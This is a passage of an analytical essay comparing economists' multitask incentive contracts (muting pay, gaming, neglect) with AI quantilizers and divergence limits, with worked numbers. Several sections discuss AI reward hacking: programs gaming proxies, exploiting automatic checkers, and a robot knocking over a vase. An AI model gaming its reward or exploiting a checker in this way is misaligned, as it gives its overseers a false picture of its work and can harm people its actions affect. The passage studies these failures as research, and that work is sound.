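*Performance Measure Congruity and Diversity in Multi-Task Principal/Agent Relations* (Feltham and Xie, 1994) and *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) express the same idea geometrically. The vector f lists the true value of one unit of effort on each task, and the vector g lists the effect of that unit on the proxy. If the agent's costs are half the sum of the squared efforts, the agent chooses effort b·g, where b is the slope of pay with respect to the proxy. Changing b therefore scales the agent's total effort but doesn't change how the agent divides it among tasks, which depends only on g.

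The ideal effort is f. The best the principal can do is to choose the point on the line through g that lies closest to f. With the risk premium included, the slope is

b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²)

where f·g is the sum of the products of matching entries and |g| is the length of g. For a risk-neutral agent this equals (|f|/|g|)·cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The ratio of lengths corrects for units. Counting money in cents instead of dollars makes g a hundred times longer and the slope a hundred times smaller, but the incentive is the same.

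The angle θ also determines how much surplus is lost. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that with a risk-neutral agent, the best contract achieves cos²θ of the surplus that would be available if the principal could dictate effort. This share is half at 45 degrees, a quarter at 60, and zero at 90, where the proxy is useless. Risk aversion further multiplies the share by |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²).

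A distorted measure does not always justify weaker pay, as Gibbons's simple cases of neglect and gaming show. In neglect, both tasks have value but only one counts toward the measure, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). In gaming, both tasks count toward the measure but only one has value, so f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees in both cases, so both lose half the available surplus, but the best slope is 1 for neglect and 0.5 for gaming. Gaming weakens pay by itself, whereas neglect does so only if the tasks compete for effort, which this cost function rules out.

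When tasks interact, the angle between f and g can misstate the lost surplus. Budde gives an example in which only the first of two tasks has value, the proxy counts both equally, and work on either makes the other easier. A moderate amount of work on the second task is therefore worthwhile. The angle between f and g implies that half the surplus is lost, but the true loss is a quarter. Budde corrects this by measuring the angle between the ideal effort and the effort the contract produces.

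### A worked example of gaming

Suppose an agent can raise the proxy U through real work t₁ or gaming t₂, so U = t₁ + t₂. The true value is t₁ − h·t₂, where h is the damage from each unit of gaming. The unmeasured harm c is the proxy minus the true value, or (1 + h)·t₂, because each unit of gaming adds a worthless point to the proxy and also does damage h. The agent's disutility from effort is (t₁² + t₂²)/2. Luck plays no part, and the agent is risk-neutral.

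Each kind of effort earns b per unit, and the next unit of each costs the agent t₁ or t₂. The agent therefore sets t₁ = t₂ = b. The true value is b(1 − h), the effort cost is b², and the surplus is

b(1 − h) − b²

which is highest at b = (1 − h)/2.

| Damage per unit of gaming, h | Best slope | Surplus at best slope | Surplus at slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.14 | −0.25 |
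| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the principal could dictate effort, the agent would do one unit of real work and no gaming, for a surplus of 0.5. When h = 0, gaming only wastes effort, but at a slope of 1 the total cost of effort equals the value of the real work, which leaves no surplus. When h is 1 or more, each unit of gaming destroys at least as much value as a unit of real work creates, so the principal should not pay for the proxy at all. The formula gives a negative slope when h exceeds 1, but an agent who is free to do nothing will do nothing at any slope of zero or below.

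In this example, the agent spends half its effort on gaming at every positive slope, so a lower slope reduces total effort without improving the mix. Weaker pay for test scores, however, leads the teacher to do more of the untested work.

The mix also depends on the person. Holmström notes that an agent may dislike manipulation on moral grounds, which acts like a higher cost. *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations* (Thiele, 2007) derives the best slope when some tasks are more costly to the agent than others. Extending that formula to harmful tasks gives a best slope of (m − h)/(m + 1) for an agent who finds gaming m times as costly as real work. With h at 0.5, the best slope is 0.25 if the two are equally costly and 0.7 if gaming is four times as costly. Thiele concludes that two people in identical jobs may need different contracts.

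Employees may still have reasons to game the measure when b is zero. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers without bonuses may still teach to the test, because good scores suggest talent and can lead to later raises. Such career incentives can even justify a higher b. If an employee could impress future employers through a showy activity of little value, the principal may need to reward measured output strongly to draw effort away from that activity.

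### What the principal has to know

These formulas give the best slope for a principal who already knows the agent's costs, how each kind of effort affects the proxy, and what each kind is worth on average. The average worth is the hardest to find out. The teacher formula, for example, requires B₂, the value of teaching that no test measures. Gibbons acknowledges that in his version nobody ever observes the agent's total contribution, even though the principal eventually receives it.

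Past data may not help much. Agents paid a fixed wage have little reason to game the measure, so records from a fixed-wage period contain little evidence about h.

A principal who is unsure about h can use its expected value in the gaming formula. Suppose there is a 95% chance that gaming is merely wasteful and a 5% chance that h is 10. The expected value is 0.5, so the best slope is 0.25, as in the table. The surplus is then about 0.19 in the likely case and −2.3 in the unlikely one. The expected surplus is 0.06, the most any slope can achieve, but the contract gives no further protection against the bad case.

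Muting also doesn't limit the loss if the expected value of h, the damage per unit of gaming, is wrong. A principal who believes that h is zero sets the slope at 0.5, and the surplus is then 0.25 − 0.5h. It becomes negative once the true h exceeds 0.5 and keeps falling as h rises. Muting reduces the amount of gaming, but the harm also depends on h, which the principal has only guessed.

Small errors can matter too. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a different multitask setting, in which they find that optimal schemes are generally fragile, meaning that a small change in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. Some economists look instead for contracts that guarantee the principal a minimum payoff in a largely unknown environment, but the multitask formulas do not guarantee this.

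### Better measures, separate jobs and ownership

Muting incentives reduces useful work as well as distortion. Holmström and Milgrom treat pay as only one of several instruments. In their teacher formula, competition between the tasks reduces the numerator by B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, the value of the untested teaching that each extra unit of test preparation displaces. The principal can use the other instruments to try to reduce that loss directly.

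Measuring the neglected task makes it safer to pay for the other one. If the principal can pay a slope b₂ for the neglected task, a short extension of the formula for a risk-neutral agent replaces B₂ with B₂ − b₂, and the loss disappears when b₂ reaches the full value, B₂. Commercial building contracts often include incentives for finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts seldom do. Holmström and Milgrom think this is because commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality, which reduces the risk that builders will sacrifice quality for speed.

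The same approach works for gaming. If an audit could measure t₂ alone, the principal could pay 1 for each unit of the proxy and deduct 1 for each unit of gaming the audit found. The agent would then do the ideal amount of real work and no gaming. Thiele shows more generally that a principal with enough suitable measures can combine them to induce the ideal division of effort. If the agent is risk-averse, however, that combination may be too noisy to be the best one.

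The extra measure can also be a person's judgement. Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer known for its piece rates, bases about half of a worker's pay on a supervisor's assessment of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A court could not easily enforce a bonus based on such an assessment, so it works only if the firm values its reputation for paying fairly, as Gibbons explains.

If no better measure exists, the principal can split the job. One teacher could cover basic skills with pay that depends strongly on test results, while another teaches higher-order thinking for a fixed wage. Neither teacher could then neglect one task for the other. Holmström and Milgrom prove a version of this for two identical workers and many small tasks. The best arrangement gives one worker all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker incentives and less strenuous work, and gives the other all the easy-to-measure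 tasks. It never makes both workers responsible for the same task, because each would then bear the risk of its results.

Holmström and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. A factory worker paid by the piece can trade quality for speed, and the employer can't make one person responsible for speed and another for quality. Splitting the job also doesn't stop gaming within the measured half, since a teacher assigned only basic skills can still hand out answers.

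The third option is to change who owns the assets, as fast-food chains do when they franchise an outlet. A driver who owns a delivery van bears the loss from neglecting it, so the firm can pay a risk-neutral driver the full value of each delivery. If pay depended only weakly on deliveries, the owner would use the van too cautiously and spend too much time on its upkeep. But the owner also bears the risk that the van loses value for other reasons. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, employment becomes the better arrangement as the agent grows more averse to risk, or as either output or the asset's value becomes noisier.

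Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein's study of the electronics industry fits this prediction. Some manufacturers used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of using in-house staff was difficulty in measuring individual salespeople's sales. According to Holmström, the independent representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, whereas the employees earned fixed wages and could sell only their employer's products.

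## Do both make the same trade of measured gain against unmeasured harm?

Both make this trade up to a point. Each has one adjustable parameter, the fraction q for a quantilizer and the slope b for a muted contract. Lowering q or raising b strengthens optimisation, which raises the measured score and, where the measure is flawed, usually the unmeasured harm too. The best setting is where a further gain in score no longer outweighs the added downside. But the downsides considered differ between the two methods, and changing b affects only an agent that has some other reason to hold back.

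### Where each dial should stop

The earlier test for the best q was that the lowest score in the slice should equal the guaranteed value. Write A for the average score in the slice, S for the score at its edge and k for the average harm under γ. The test then becomes

A − S = k/q

Slightly raising the probability cap, 1/q, moves probability from actions at the edge of the slice to those inside it. Per unit of cap, the expected score rises by q(A − S) and the worst-case expected harm by k. At the best q, these two rates are equal. In the earlier example, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and k = 1, the gap between the average and edge scores, A − S, is 50q. The best q is then about 0.14, where that gap and the worst-case expected harm are both about 7 points.

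By the same calculation, each extra point of score in this example adds 1/(50q²) points of harm. That is 0.02 points at q = 1, 1 point at the best q, and 200 points at q = 0.01.

For the contract, take the gaming example, in which the agent does b units of real work and b units of gaming. Raising b by a small amount d adds 2d to the proxy, (1 + h)d to the unmeasured harm, and 2b·d to the agent's cost of effort, which the principal has to cover through the salary. The gain equals the two costs when

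2 = (1 + h) + 2b

This rearranges to the earlier result, b = (1 − h)/2.

Under the contract, each point does (1 + h)/2 of harm whatever the slope, but the effort behind each further point costs more as the slope rises. If h is 0.5, each point does 0.75 of harm and so has a true value of 0.25. The principal should stop at a slope of 0.25, where the effort behind the next point also costs 0.25. A good contract therefore pays the agent the true value of each point. A quantilizer's designer has no effort to pay for and keeps going until the next point is worth nothing in the worst case.

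That difference weakens the case for treating the two as the same trade. If effort were free in the gaming example, true value would be b(1 − h), which grows without limit for any h below 1, so the principal would want the steepest slope available. When h is below 1, muting the slope saves wasted effort but is not needed to keep the harm from outgrowing the gain.

Muting protects against harm in its own right only if harm grows faster than the score. For example, if the damage from gaming were ½h·t₂², true value would be b − ½hb². This would peak at a slope of b = 1/h even if effort were free, much as net value peaks at an intermediate q.

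### One model for both

The following model puts the two methods side by side. It is a construction for this comparison and comes from neither literature. An agent chooses a probability distribution P over actions to maximise

b·E_P[U] − D(P)

where E_P[U] is the expected score under P, and D(P) is what it costs the agent to leave its default behaviour. A salary would add a constant and change nothing. The form of D determines which method comes out.

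| Cost of leaving the default | What the agent does | Effect of halving b |
|---|---|---|
| Effort: (t₁² + t₂²)/2 | b units each of real work and gaming | Halves both |
| KL penalty: λ·KL(P‖γ) | Takes each action with probability proportional to γ(a)·exp(bU(a)/λ) | Same as doubling λ |
| Hard cap: zero if P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, otherwise infinite | Acts as a q-quantilizer | None |
| No cost | Takes the highest-scoring action | None |

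The effort row describes the muted contract, with doing nothing as the default. The cap row follows from Taylor's proof that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score the cap allows.

In the KL row, KL(P‖γ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P(a)/γ(a)). It is large when the agent often takes actions that were rare under γ, and the weight λ sets the size of the penalty for this. At the agent's optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help, so bU(a) − λ·ln(P(a)/γ(a)) is the same for every action. Solving for P(a) gives the exponential formula in the table, which economists call the logit model of choice. *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000) derives it from the assumption that carrying out a choice precisely takes effort.

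With a KL penalty, the principal's best slope has a simple form. Raising b/λ slightly changes the average of any quantity in proportion to that quantity's covariance with the score. Write V = U − c for true value. If the penalty stands for real effort that the principal has to compensate, surplus is highest at

b = Cov(V, U) / Var(U)

This is the coefficient from a regression of true value on the score across the actions the agent takes, and it measures how much true value comes with a point of score. Baker's formula for the best slope in a single-task job is also a regression coefficient. If the penalty is only a term in a program and nobody bears it, the designer should keep raising b/λ until the coefficient falls to zero. Both designers look at the same quantity but stop at different values of it.

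In the example with scores from 0 to 100, the best KL-penalised agent that bears no real cost has a b/λ of about 0.1. It scores 90 on average and does 10 points of harm, for a net value of 80. The best quantilizer has a net value of 86. It is expected to do better here because the harmful actions are the ones whose probability the KL agent raises most.

### What happens when the reward is halved

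Halving a pure maximiser's reward doesn't change which action is best, because if action a scores higher than action b, half of a's score is still higher than half of b's. The change of scale may affect how fast a learning algorithm trains. Since muting only scales the reward down, this is the main disanalogy between the two fields.

The trading program from the earlier example shows how far the result depends on the cost in the model. Suppose the full slope makes b/λ equal to 1 per $10,000 of profit for a KL-penalised version of the program. The chance that each version causes a crash is then:

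| Slope | Maximiser | KL-penalised program | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 92% | 1% |
| Half | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Quarter | 100% | 1% | 1% |

Muting is extremely effective at making the KL-penalised program less likely to cause a crash, but it also greatly reduces profit. At a quarter of the slope, the program's expected profit is about $7,500, compared with $13,350 for the quantilizer at almost the same chance of a crash. The KL-penalised program responds to the size of each score, so it favours a $100,000 trade far more strongly than a $15,000 one. The only way to weaken that preference is to weaken its preference for every other trade too. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it would still cause the crash 1% of the time even if doing so earned a billion dollars.

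Lowering the slope of an incentive changes how people behave because work tires them, cheating troubles some of them, and time spent on one task is lost to another. An employer doesn't have to design these deterrents, but does have to compensate people for them. A program has no such deterrents unless someone writes them in. If a designer adds a KL penalty with weight λ, lowering the slope b has the same effect as raising λ, since only their ratio matters. If the designer imposes a hard cap, lowering the slope has no further effect.

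Even if nobody would set b to zero for a program, the case shows how a program can differ from a person. A teacher on a fixed wage goes on teaching, but a maximiser with a slope of zero is indifferent between all actions, including the crash. Of the agents in the table of costs, only those with an effort cost or a KL penalty fall back on their default when the reward disappears. The capped agent can then pick anything the cap permits, unless its designer adds a rule for breaking ties.

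### Paying an agent to behave like a quantilizer

Contract theorists have studied agents who, as in the common model, choose a whole distribution of results. In one such model, from Hébert's *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (2018), an entrepreneur raises money from investors who fear both lax effort and excessive risk-taking. The entrepreneur's cost is proportional to the KL divergence of the chosen distribution from a default one, according to Georgiadis's review, *Contracting with Moral Hazard* (2022).

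Hébert finds that the best security for the entrepreneur to sell is debt. The entrepreneur receives nothing until the debt is repaid and every further dollar after that, which is hardly a muted incentive. But output is what the parties in this model care about, and there is no unmeasured harm, so the result doesn't count against muting incentives when the measure is incomplete.

Mattsson and Weibull (2023), in *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, also let the agent pick any distribution, with an effort cost that does not change when outcomes with the same pay are merged. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, treat the problem more generally. They show that, to induce a given distribution, the agent's utility from the wage for each outcome must equal the marginal cost of making that outcome more likely, plus a constant. If pay for some outcome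 were higher, the agent would shift more probability towards it.

Their main model rules out a KL cost. They assume that better distributions always cost more, whereas a KL penalty also charges the agent for doing worse than its default. But Georgiadis and colleagues do not need that assumption for the pay condition, so it can be carried over to a risk-neutral agent with a KL cost. Pay for action a must then be

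w(a) = λ·ln(P(a)/γ(a)) + a constant

For such an agent to act as a quantilizer, its pay must be flat inside the slice. A quantilizer makes every action there 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the logarithm is the same for all of them. Below the slice, pay must be low enough to keep the agent away. Apart from ties at the edge, a quantilizer therefore acts like a KL-penalised agent that gets the same bonus for any score above a pass mark. Within the passing range, the agent keeps to the proportions of γ because departing from them would increase its KL penalty without increasing its pay.

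With a finite bonus, the agent sometimes misses the pass mark. If the pass mark is set at the top tenth of γ, a bonus of about 6.8λ lowers the failure rate to 1%.

The contract that matches a quantilizer differs in shape from a muted one. A muted linear contract still pays more for the crash than for the takeover bet, though by a smaller margin, while the quantilizer's contract, a pass mark, pays the same for both. The match between quantilizer and pass mark depends on the KL cost, however, and people at work often respond to pass marks in other ways, as the Heinz managers did.

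### Constraints, quotas and random rewards

A hard cap restricts what the agent may do and leaves its reward alone, so the quantilizer may be more like a rule than a pay scheme. Holmström and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by removing whatever competes with it.

Their example is personal business during working hours. They assume an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it, since a rule against personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of the day. Employees continue each permitted activity until another hour of it is worth no more to them than an hour's commission. The employer should permit an activity only if, at that point, its average benefit per hour exceeds what the employee's time is worth to the firm.

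Suppose an hour of work is worth $40 and the benefit of some activity grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so the average benefit per hour is always twice the marginal benefit. With a commission of $10 an hour, the employee continues the activity until its average benefit falls to $20 an hour, which is less than the $40 the work is worth, so the employer should ban it. With a commission of $30, the average benefit is $60, and the employer should allow it.

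Weak incentive pay and strict rules therefore go together. A salesperson on commission can run errands in the afternoon, while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage works under many prohibitions. Holmström and Milgrom regard the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. Employers should ban the most tempting activities, even if they are also the most valuable, because employees would otherwise spend too long on them.

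An employer's ban loosely resembles a quantilizer because it restricts behavior that pay cannot control. But the employer must know which activities to forbid, while a quantilizer caps the probability of every action, so no one has to identify the harmful ones. The employer's rules are also tightest when pay incentives are weakest, whereas a quantilizer's cap doesn't depend on the strength of the incentive.

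Quotas come closer. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel 2011) studies a principal who leaves many decisions to a better-informed agent without knowing how the agent is biased. For example, a school and a teacher both want better students to get better grades, but the teacher may be too generous, too harsh, or too fond of extreme grades. Frankel looks for the rule that gives the school the best result if it has the worst possible teacher. That rule is a strict curve, under which, say, the top 10% of the class get an A and the next 15% an A−. The teacher then decides only how to rank the students, and the school and teacher agree about ranking, so every type of teacher behaves as if they shared the school's preferences.

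The general version of the rule lets the agent randomise, as long as it takes each action the right number of times in total. A probability cap is a looser restriction of the same kind. If teachers have usually given A's to 20% of students, a quota holds that share at 20%, while a cap with q = 0.5 would let it rise to 40%.

Frankel also explains that bonuses would not improve on the quota in the worst case, because a principal who does not know how the agent weighs money against the decision itself cannot set a useful bonus. A righteous teacher would ignore it, and an apathetic one would pursue it before considering the students. The slope does not matter here for a different reason than under a hard cap, but the practical lesson is similar. Someone who knows very little about the agent may do better to restrict actions than to adjust rewards.

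The more the school knows about the teacher's bias, the looser its rule can be. If the school is sure that the teacher's only bias is towards higher or lower grades in general, it can fix the class average and let the teacher choose the individual grades. That rule would fail with a teacher who prefers to give everyone a B. Similarly, a smaller estimate of the average error k lets the designers of a quantilizer choose a smaller q.

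The two approaches differ in what they require of the agent's preferences. Frankel's result requires the agent to agree with the principal about the ranking. A teacher who wanted the worst students to get the best grades could meet the quota exactly and still do a great deal of damage. The quantilizer's bound requires no such agreement, because the cap limits each decision separately, so the agent cannot save its rare actions for when they would do the most harm.

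Contract theory also includes randomness as a defence against gaming, but there the principal randomizes rather than the agent. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, consider an agent with two tasks who finds one easier, without the principal knowing which. The principal wants both done. If pay rewards the two tasks equally, the agent does only the easier one, however small the difference in difficulty. If the principal instead tosses a coin to decide which task to reward, and the agent has to work before learning the result, a risk-averse agent will do some of each as insurance. Speed cameras that change location and random tax audits rely on the same uncertainty.

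If one task costs the agent m times as much effort as the other, the gap between the two efforts under the coin toss is

ln(m) / (r·b)

where r is the agent's risk aversion and b is the slope on whichever task counts. The formula holds as long as the agent does some of both. Take a task that is 20% harder, with r = 1 and a slope of 2. Equal pay for both tasks leads to 2 units of effort on the easier one and none on the other. The coin toss leads to 0.46 and 0.37. Doubling the slope raises these to 0.85 and 0.81, so a steeper slope makes the agent's work more balanced. Here muting would make the distortion worse.

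The coin toss exposes the agent to additional risk, and the principal has to compensate the agent for it. Ederer and colleagues find that the scheme can still beat every fixed linear scheme in certain settings, if the principal cares enough about balance. The published version, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), reports that in some environments the scheme eliminates the loss caused by the agent's hidden information.

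However, a coin toss over rewards does not produce a quantilizer. As r approaches zero in the formula, the gap grows until the agent gives up the harder task, because a risk-neutral agent gains nothing from insurance. A program that maximises its expected score is risk-neutral about the score. It would treat a coin toss between two tests as their average and could always take the single action that scores best on that average. A quantilizer's protection comes from randomness in its own choice of action, and random rewards don't force a maximiser to choose randomly.

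### Contract theory applied to AI

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply the economists' argument to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They compare a reward function to a contract that cannot cover every contingency, and they expect omissions to be routine. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but it is two, because the robot must also avoid hurting people in the break room. They draw on Holmström and Milgrom to argue that it may be right to reward a measurable task less than one could. For example, speed is easy to reward in a self-driving car, but cooperation with other drivers is much harder to reward reliably, and a strong reward for speed would swamp the reward for cooperation.

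The reward-scaling argument shows that this advice works if the car also has a reward for cooperation, even a poor one, because lowering the reward for speed then gives cooperation more relative weight. If the car is rewarded only for speed and penalized for nothing, halving the speed reward doesn't change its behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that human agents come with their own utility functions, while a designer chooses an AI system's goals. They correctly reply that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the stated reward differs from what people want. This justifies using contract theory to describe the problem, but it doesn't show that the theory's remedies would work for AI systems, since muting relies on the agent's own utility function to guide its behavior when pay is weak.

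In one of their examples, a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes walks around a vase in the way. Breaking it could bring a charge for the damage, a bad reputation, or a guilty conscience, and the worker understands these penalties as part of the job. A robot with the same explicit reward knocks the vase over. Halving the pay per box makes the worker less hurried and perhaps more careful. Halving the robot's reward doesn't change its path, because it has no implied penalties to weigh against the reward.

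Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also propose the opposite of muting. When a contract cannot specify what matters, it can be best to sell the firm to the agent, who then gains or loses from everything the firm does. For a program that tags photographs on a social network, this could mean adding a reward for the network's growth, or a penalty for bad publicity, to the reward for correct tags. In the geometric terms used earlier, this turns the proxy towards true value instead of shortening the slope. But network growth is also a proxy, and a program might find ways to game it.

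Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build a formal model in which an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and its developers evaluate only some of them. The evaluation has weight α in the system's behaviour (Wang and Huang call it λ). The system gives a measured dimension with reward rᵢ and true value wᵢ the weight αrᵢ + (1 − α)wᵢ, and an unmeasured one only (1 − α)wᵢ. They prove that an unmeasured dimension never gets more effort than the principal would want and, under their standard conditions, gets less.

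Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as AI systems use more tools, because pairs of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one dimension of quality, 10 tools have 55 dimensions and 100 tools have 5,050. Developers who can evaluate only two dimensions per tool would cover 36% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang reject the reply that one overall score could cover everything, because they count a single score as a single dimension. That count is questionable, because the agent in their own model maximises a single weighted sum, which can reward many dimensions at once.

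Lowering α corresponds to muting, and in this model it works very well. Suppose two dimensions have equal value, but only one is measured, and the reward for that one equals its true value. If quality is the square root of effort, the best split of effort is even. The unmeasured dimension gets 20% of the effort at α = 0.5, 36% at α = 0.25, and 50% at α = 0.

Wang and Huang call wider evaluation and a lower α complements, but their inequality implies that the two are substitutes, because lowering α is most valuable when coverage is poor. The same is true in the contract model, where measuring the neglected task makes it safer to offer strong incentives for the other.

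The good result at α = 0 depends on the assumption that the principal's own values control, in exactly the right proportions, whatever part of the system's behaviour the evaluation does not. Wang and Huang estimate α by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. That comparison can show how much the evaluation matters, but not whether the principal's values control the rest.

If the remainder is empty instead, the measured dimension has weight αr₁ and the unmeasured one has weight zero. Because the effort budget is fixed, only relative weights matter, so the system puts all its effort into the measured dimension at every positive α. Halving the weight of the evaluation changes nothing, as with the maximiser. If the remainder is some other aim that the system picked up in training, a lower α gives that aim more influence.

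## Where do the formal guarantees differ?

The guarantees differ mainly in what the designer has to know before choosing a setting. Taylor's bound holds for any q and every non-negative harm function, whereas an employer must know the harm to calculate the best slope. Georgiadis points out that in the standard model of contracts, everyone knows all the parameters from the start.

Taylor's bound puts a ceiling on harm, while the contract formula gives the slope with the highest expected surplus for one set of costs and values. If the true costs and values are different, the formula doesn't limit the resulting loss.

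Neither result limits how far the outcome can fall short of the truly best action. A quantilizer can miss nearly all the available value, and a muted contract yields only 3% of the possible surplus when the angle between effort's effects on true value and its effects on the proxy is 80 degrees.

### When the estimates are wrong

In the gaming example, a slope of 0.5, chosen in the belief that h is zero, gives a surplus of −1.25 if h is actually 3. The loss grows without limit as h increases, whereas a slope of zero would have lost nothing.

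Underestimating the average harm k also weakens the guarantee. In the example with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a designer who believes k is 1 sets q at about 0.14, which would guarantee a net value of 85.9. If k is really 20, the guarantee drops to about −48, whereas setting q at 0.63 would have guaranteed 37. The guarantee has no lower limit here either, since each extra unit of k lowers it by about 7.

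The quantilizer's theorem therefore doesn't protect a designer who is badly wrong about k. But k describes ordinary behaviour, so designers can estimate it, if imperfectly, before they optimise anything, whereas records from a period of fixed wages contain little evidence about h. The figure of −48 is also a worst case. If every action caused a harm of 20, the same quantilizer would have a net value of 73. The contract's −1.25, by contrast, is the employer's expected surplus when h is 3.

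The number of ways to game the measure matters for the contract as well. Suppose there are m of them, each as costly to the agent as in the original example. The agent does b units of each, and the surplus becomes

b(1 − mh) − (m + 1)b²/2

The unmeasured harm, m(1 + h)b, grows in proportion to m. An employer who knows of one harmless-looking trick when there are ten sets the slope at 0.5 instead of the best value, 1/11, and gets a surplus of −0.875 even though h is zero. A single trick that becomes ten times easier for the agent has the same effect.

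A quantilizer's bound is the same whether the harmful 0.1% of actions are one trick or a thousand, because it depends only on their total harm under γ. A trick that nobody would try under γ adds nothing to k, and the quantilizer never uses it. Each extra trick that people do use adds to k and raises the bound.

### Which limit controls which harm

A probability cap is only one way to keep an agent close to γ. Designers of learning systems more often limit the KL divergence, and some researchers favour the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average under γ of (P(a)/γ(a) − 1)². Each limit controls expected harm, but under different conditions:

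| Limit on the agent | Bound on expected harm | What the harm must have under γ |
|---|---|---|
| Cap: P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q | E_γ[c] / q | A finite mean |
| Chi-squared | E_γ[c] + √(χ² · Var_γ(c)) | A finite variance |
| KL | (KL + ln E_γ[exp(sc)]) / s, for any s > 0 | Light tails |

The chi-squared bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how strongly the harm can vary together with the ratio P/γ. The KL bound is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every positive s, so a designer can choose the s that makes it tightest. But it is useful only if the harm has "light tails", meaning that the average of exp(sc) is finite for some positive s. Roughly, the chance of a harm larger than x has to fall at least exponentially as x grows.

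The bounds differ because the limits treat rare actions differently. Each time the agent takes an action it has made 1,000 times as likely as under γ, chi-squared adds about 1,000 to the total, while KL adds only 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give this as a reason to prefer chi-squared to KL. A cap of 10 prevents the agent from making any action more than 10 times as likely as under γ.

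A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of 10, a χ² of 9 and a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. The next table uses these values as limits and shows how often an agent could take one harmful action under each, with the expected harm in brackets. Average harm under γ is 1 in both rows.

| Harmful action | Cap of 10 | χ² of 9 | KL of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of 1,000, taken once in 1,000 under γ | 1% (10) | 9.6% (96) | 43% (432) |
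| Harm of 1 million, taken once in a million under γ | 0.001% (10) | 0.3% (3,000) | 20% (203,000) |

As the harm becomes rarer and larger, the cap still limits expected harm to 10, while the other two limits allow more and more.

A strict KL limit can still be useful. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses training on rewards from an automatic checker, notes that the chance of exploiting the checker stays small when both the KL limit and the chance under the original system are small. With a KL of 0.01, the agent in the first row could take the harmful action at most 0.8% of the time. But expected harm depends on how bad the exploit is as well as how often it happens.

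If harm varies little under γ, the chi-squared bound is lower than the cap's bound. A quantilizer has both guarantees, because a cap of 1/q also limits χ² to at most 1/q − 1.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that connects all three limits. The Rényi divergence of order n is

ln E_γ[(P/γ)ⁿ] / (n − 1)

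The Rényi divergence of order n approaches KL as n approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at n = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P/γ as n goes to infinity. It never decreases as n rises, so a limit at a high order is at least as strict as the same limit at a low one. By Hölder's inequality, a limit of order n bounds the expected harm c whenever the average of c^(n/(n−1)) under γ is finite. The exponent is 2 at order 2 and 11 at order 1.1.

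Zhang and colleagues also derive the highest-scoring rule under each limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to permit choosing only top-scoring actions, the rule drops every action below some score t and weights the others by γ(a) · (U(a) − t)^(1/(n−1)). At order n = 2, the factor multiplying γ(a) rises linearly with the score above t. As n grows, the exponent approaches zero and this factor evens out across the remaining actions, so the limiting rule is the quantilizer.

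### Same cap, different scores

If the designer is mainly concerned with the cap, a KL penalty does worse than a quantilizer in the uniform example. The KL-penalised agent that averages 90 on the proxy makes its most favoured action about 10 times as likely as it is under γ. A 0.1-quantilizer has the same cap, and so the same worst-case harm, but averages 95.

The comparison reverses if the designer cares about KL divergence itself. The agent that averages 90 has a KL divergence of only 1.3. If it were allowed the quantilizer's 2.3, it would average 96.3, but its most favoured action would be 27 times as likely as under γ. Each rule scores highest under its own kind of limit, so a designer has to decide which kind of harm to guard against before comparing scores.

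Laidlaw and colleagues use chi-squared for a guarantee about true value. They assume that the proxy and true value have a positive correlation ρ under γ. With both measured in standard deviations under γ, they prove that

gain in true value ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

The proxy is the sum of a part that varies linearly with true value and an error uncorrelated with true value. The error has variance 1 − ρ², so by the chi-squared bound, optimisation can raise its average by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from an increase in true value.

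This guarantee doesn't require non-negative harm or an estimate of k, but it can be much weaker. In the uniform example with k = 1, the correlation is about 0.65. The highest true value that the inequality can guarantee is then about 62 (a calculation not in the paper), compared with 85.9 for the best quantilizer. A designer who knew only the correlation and the two standard deviations could guarantee only the lower figure.

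### Heavy-tailed errors

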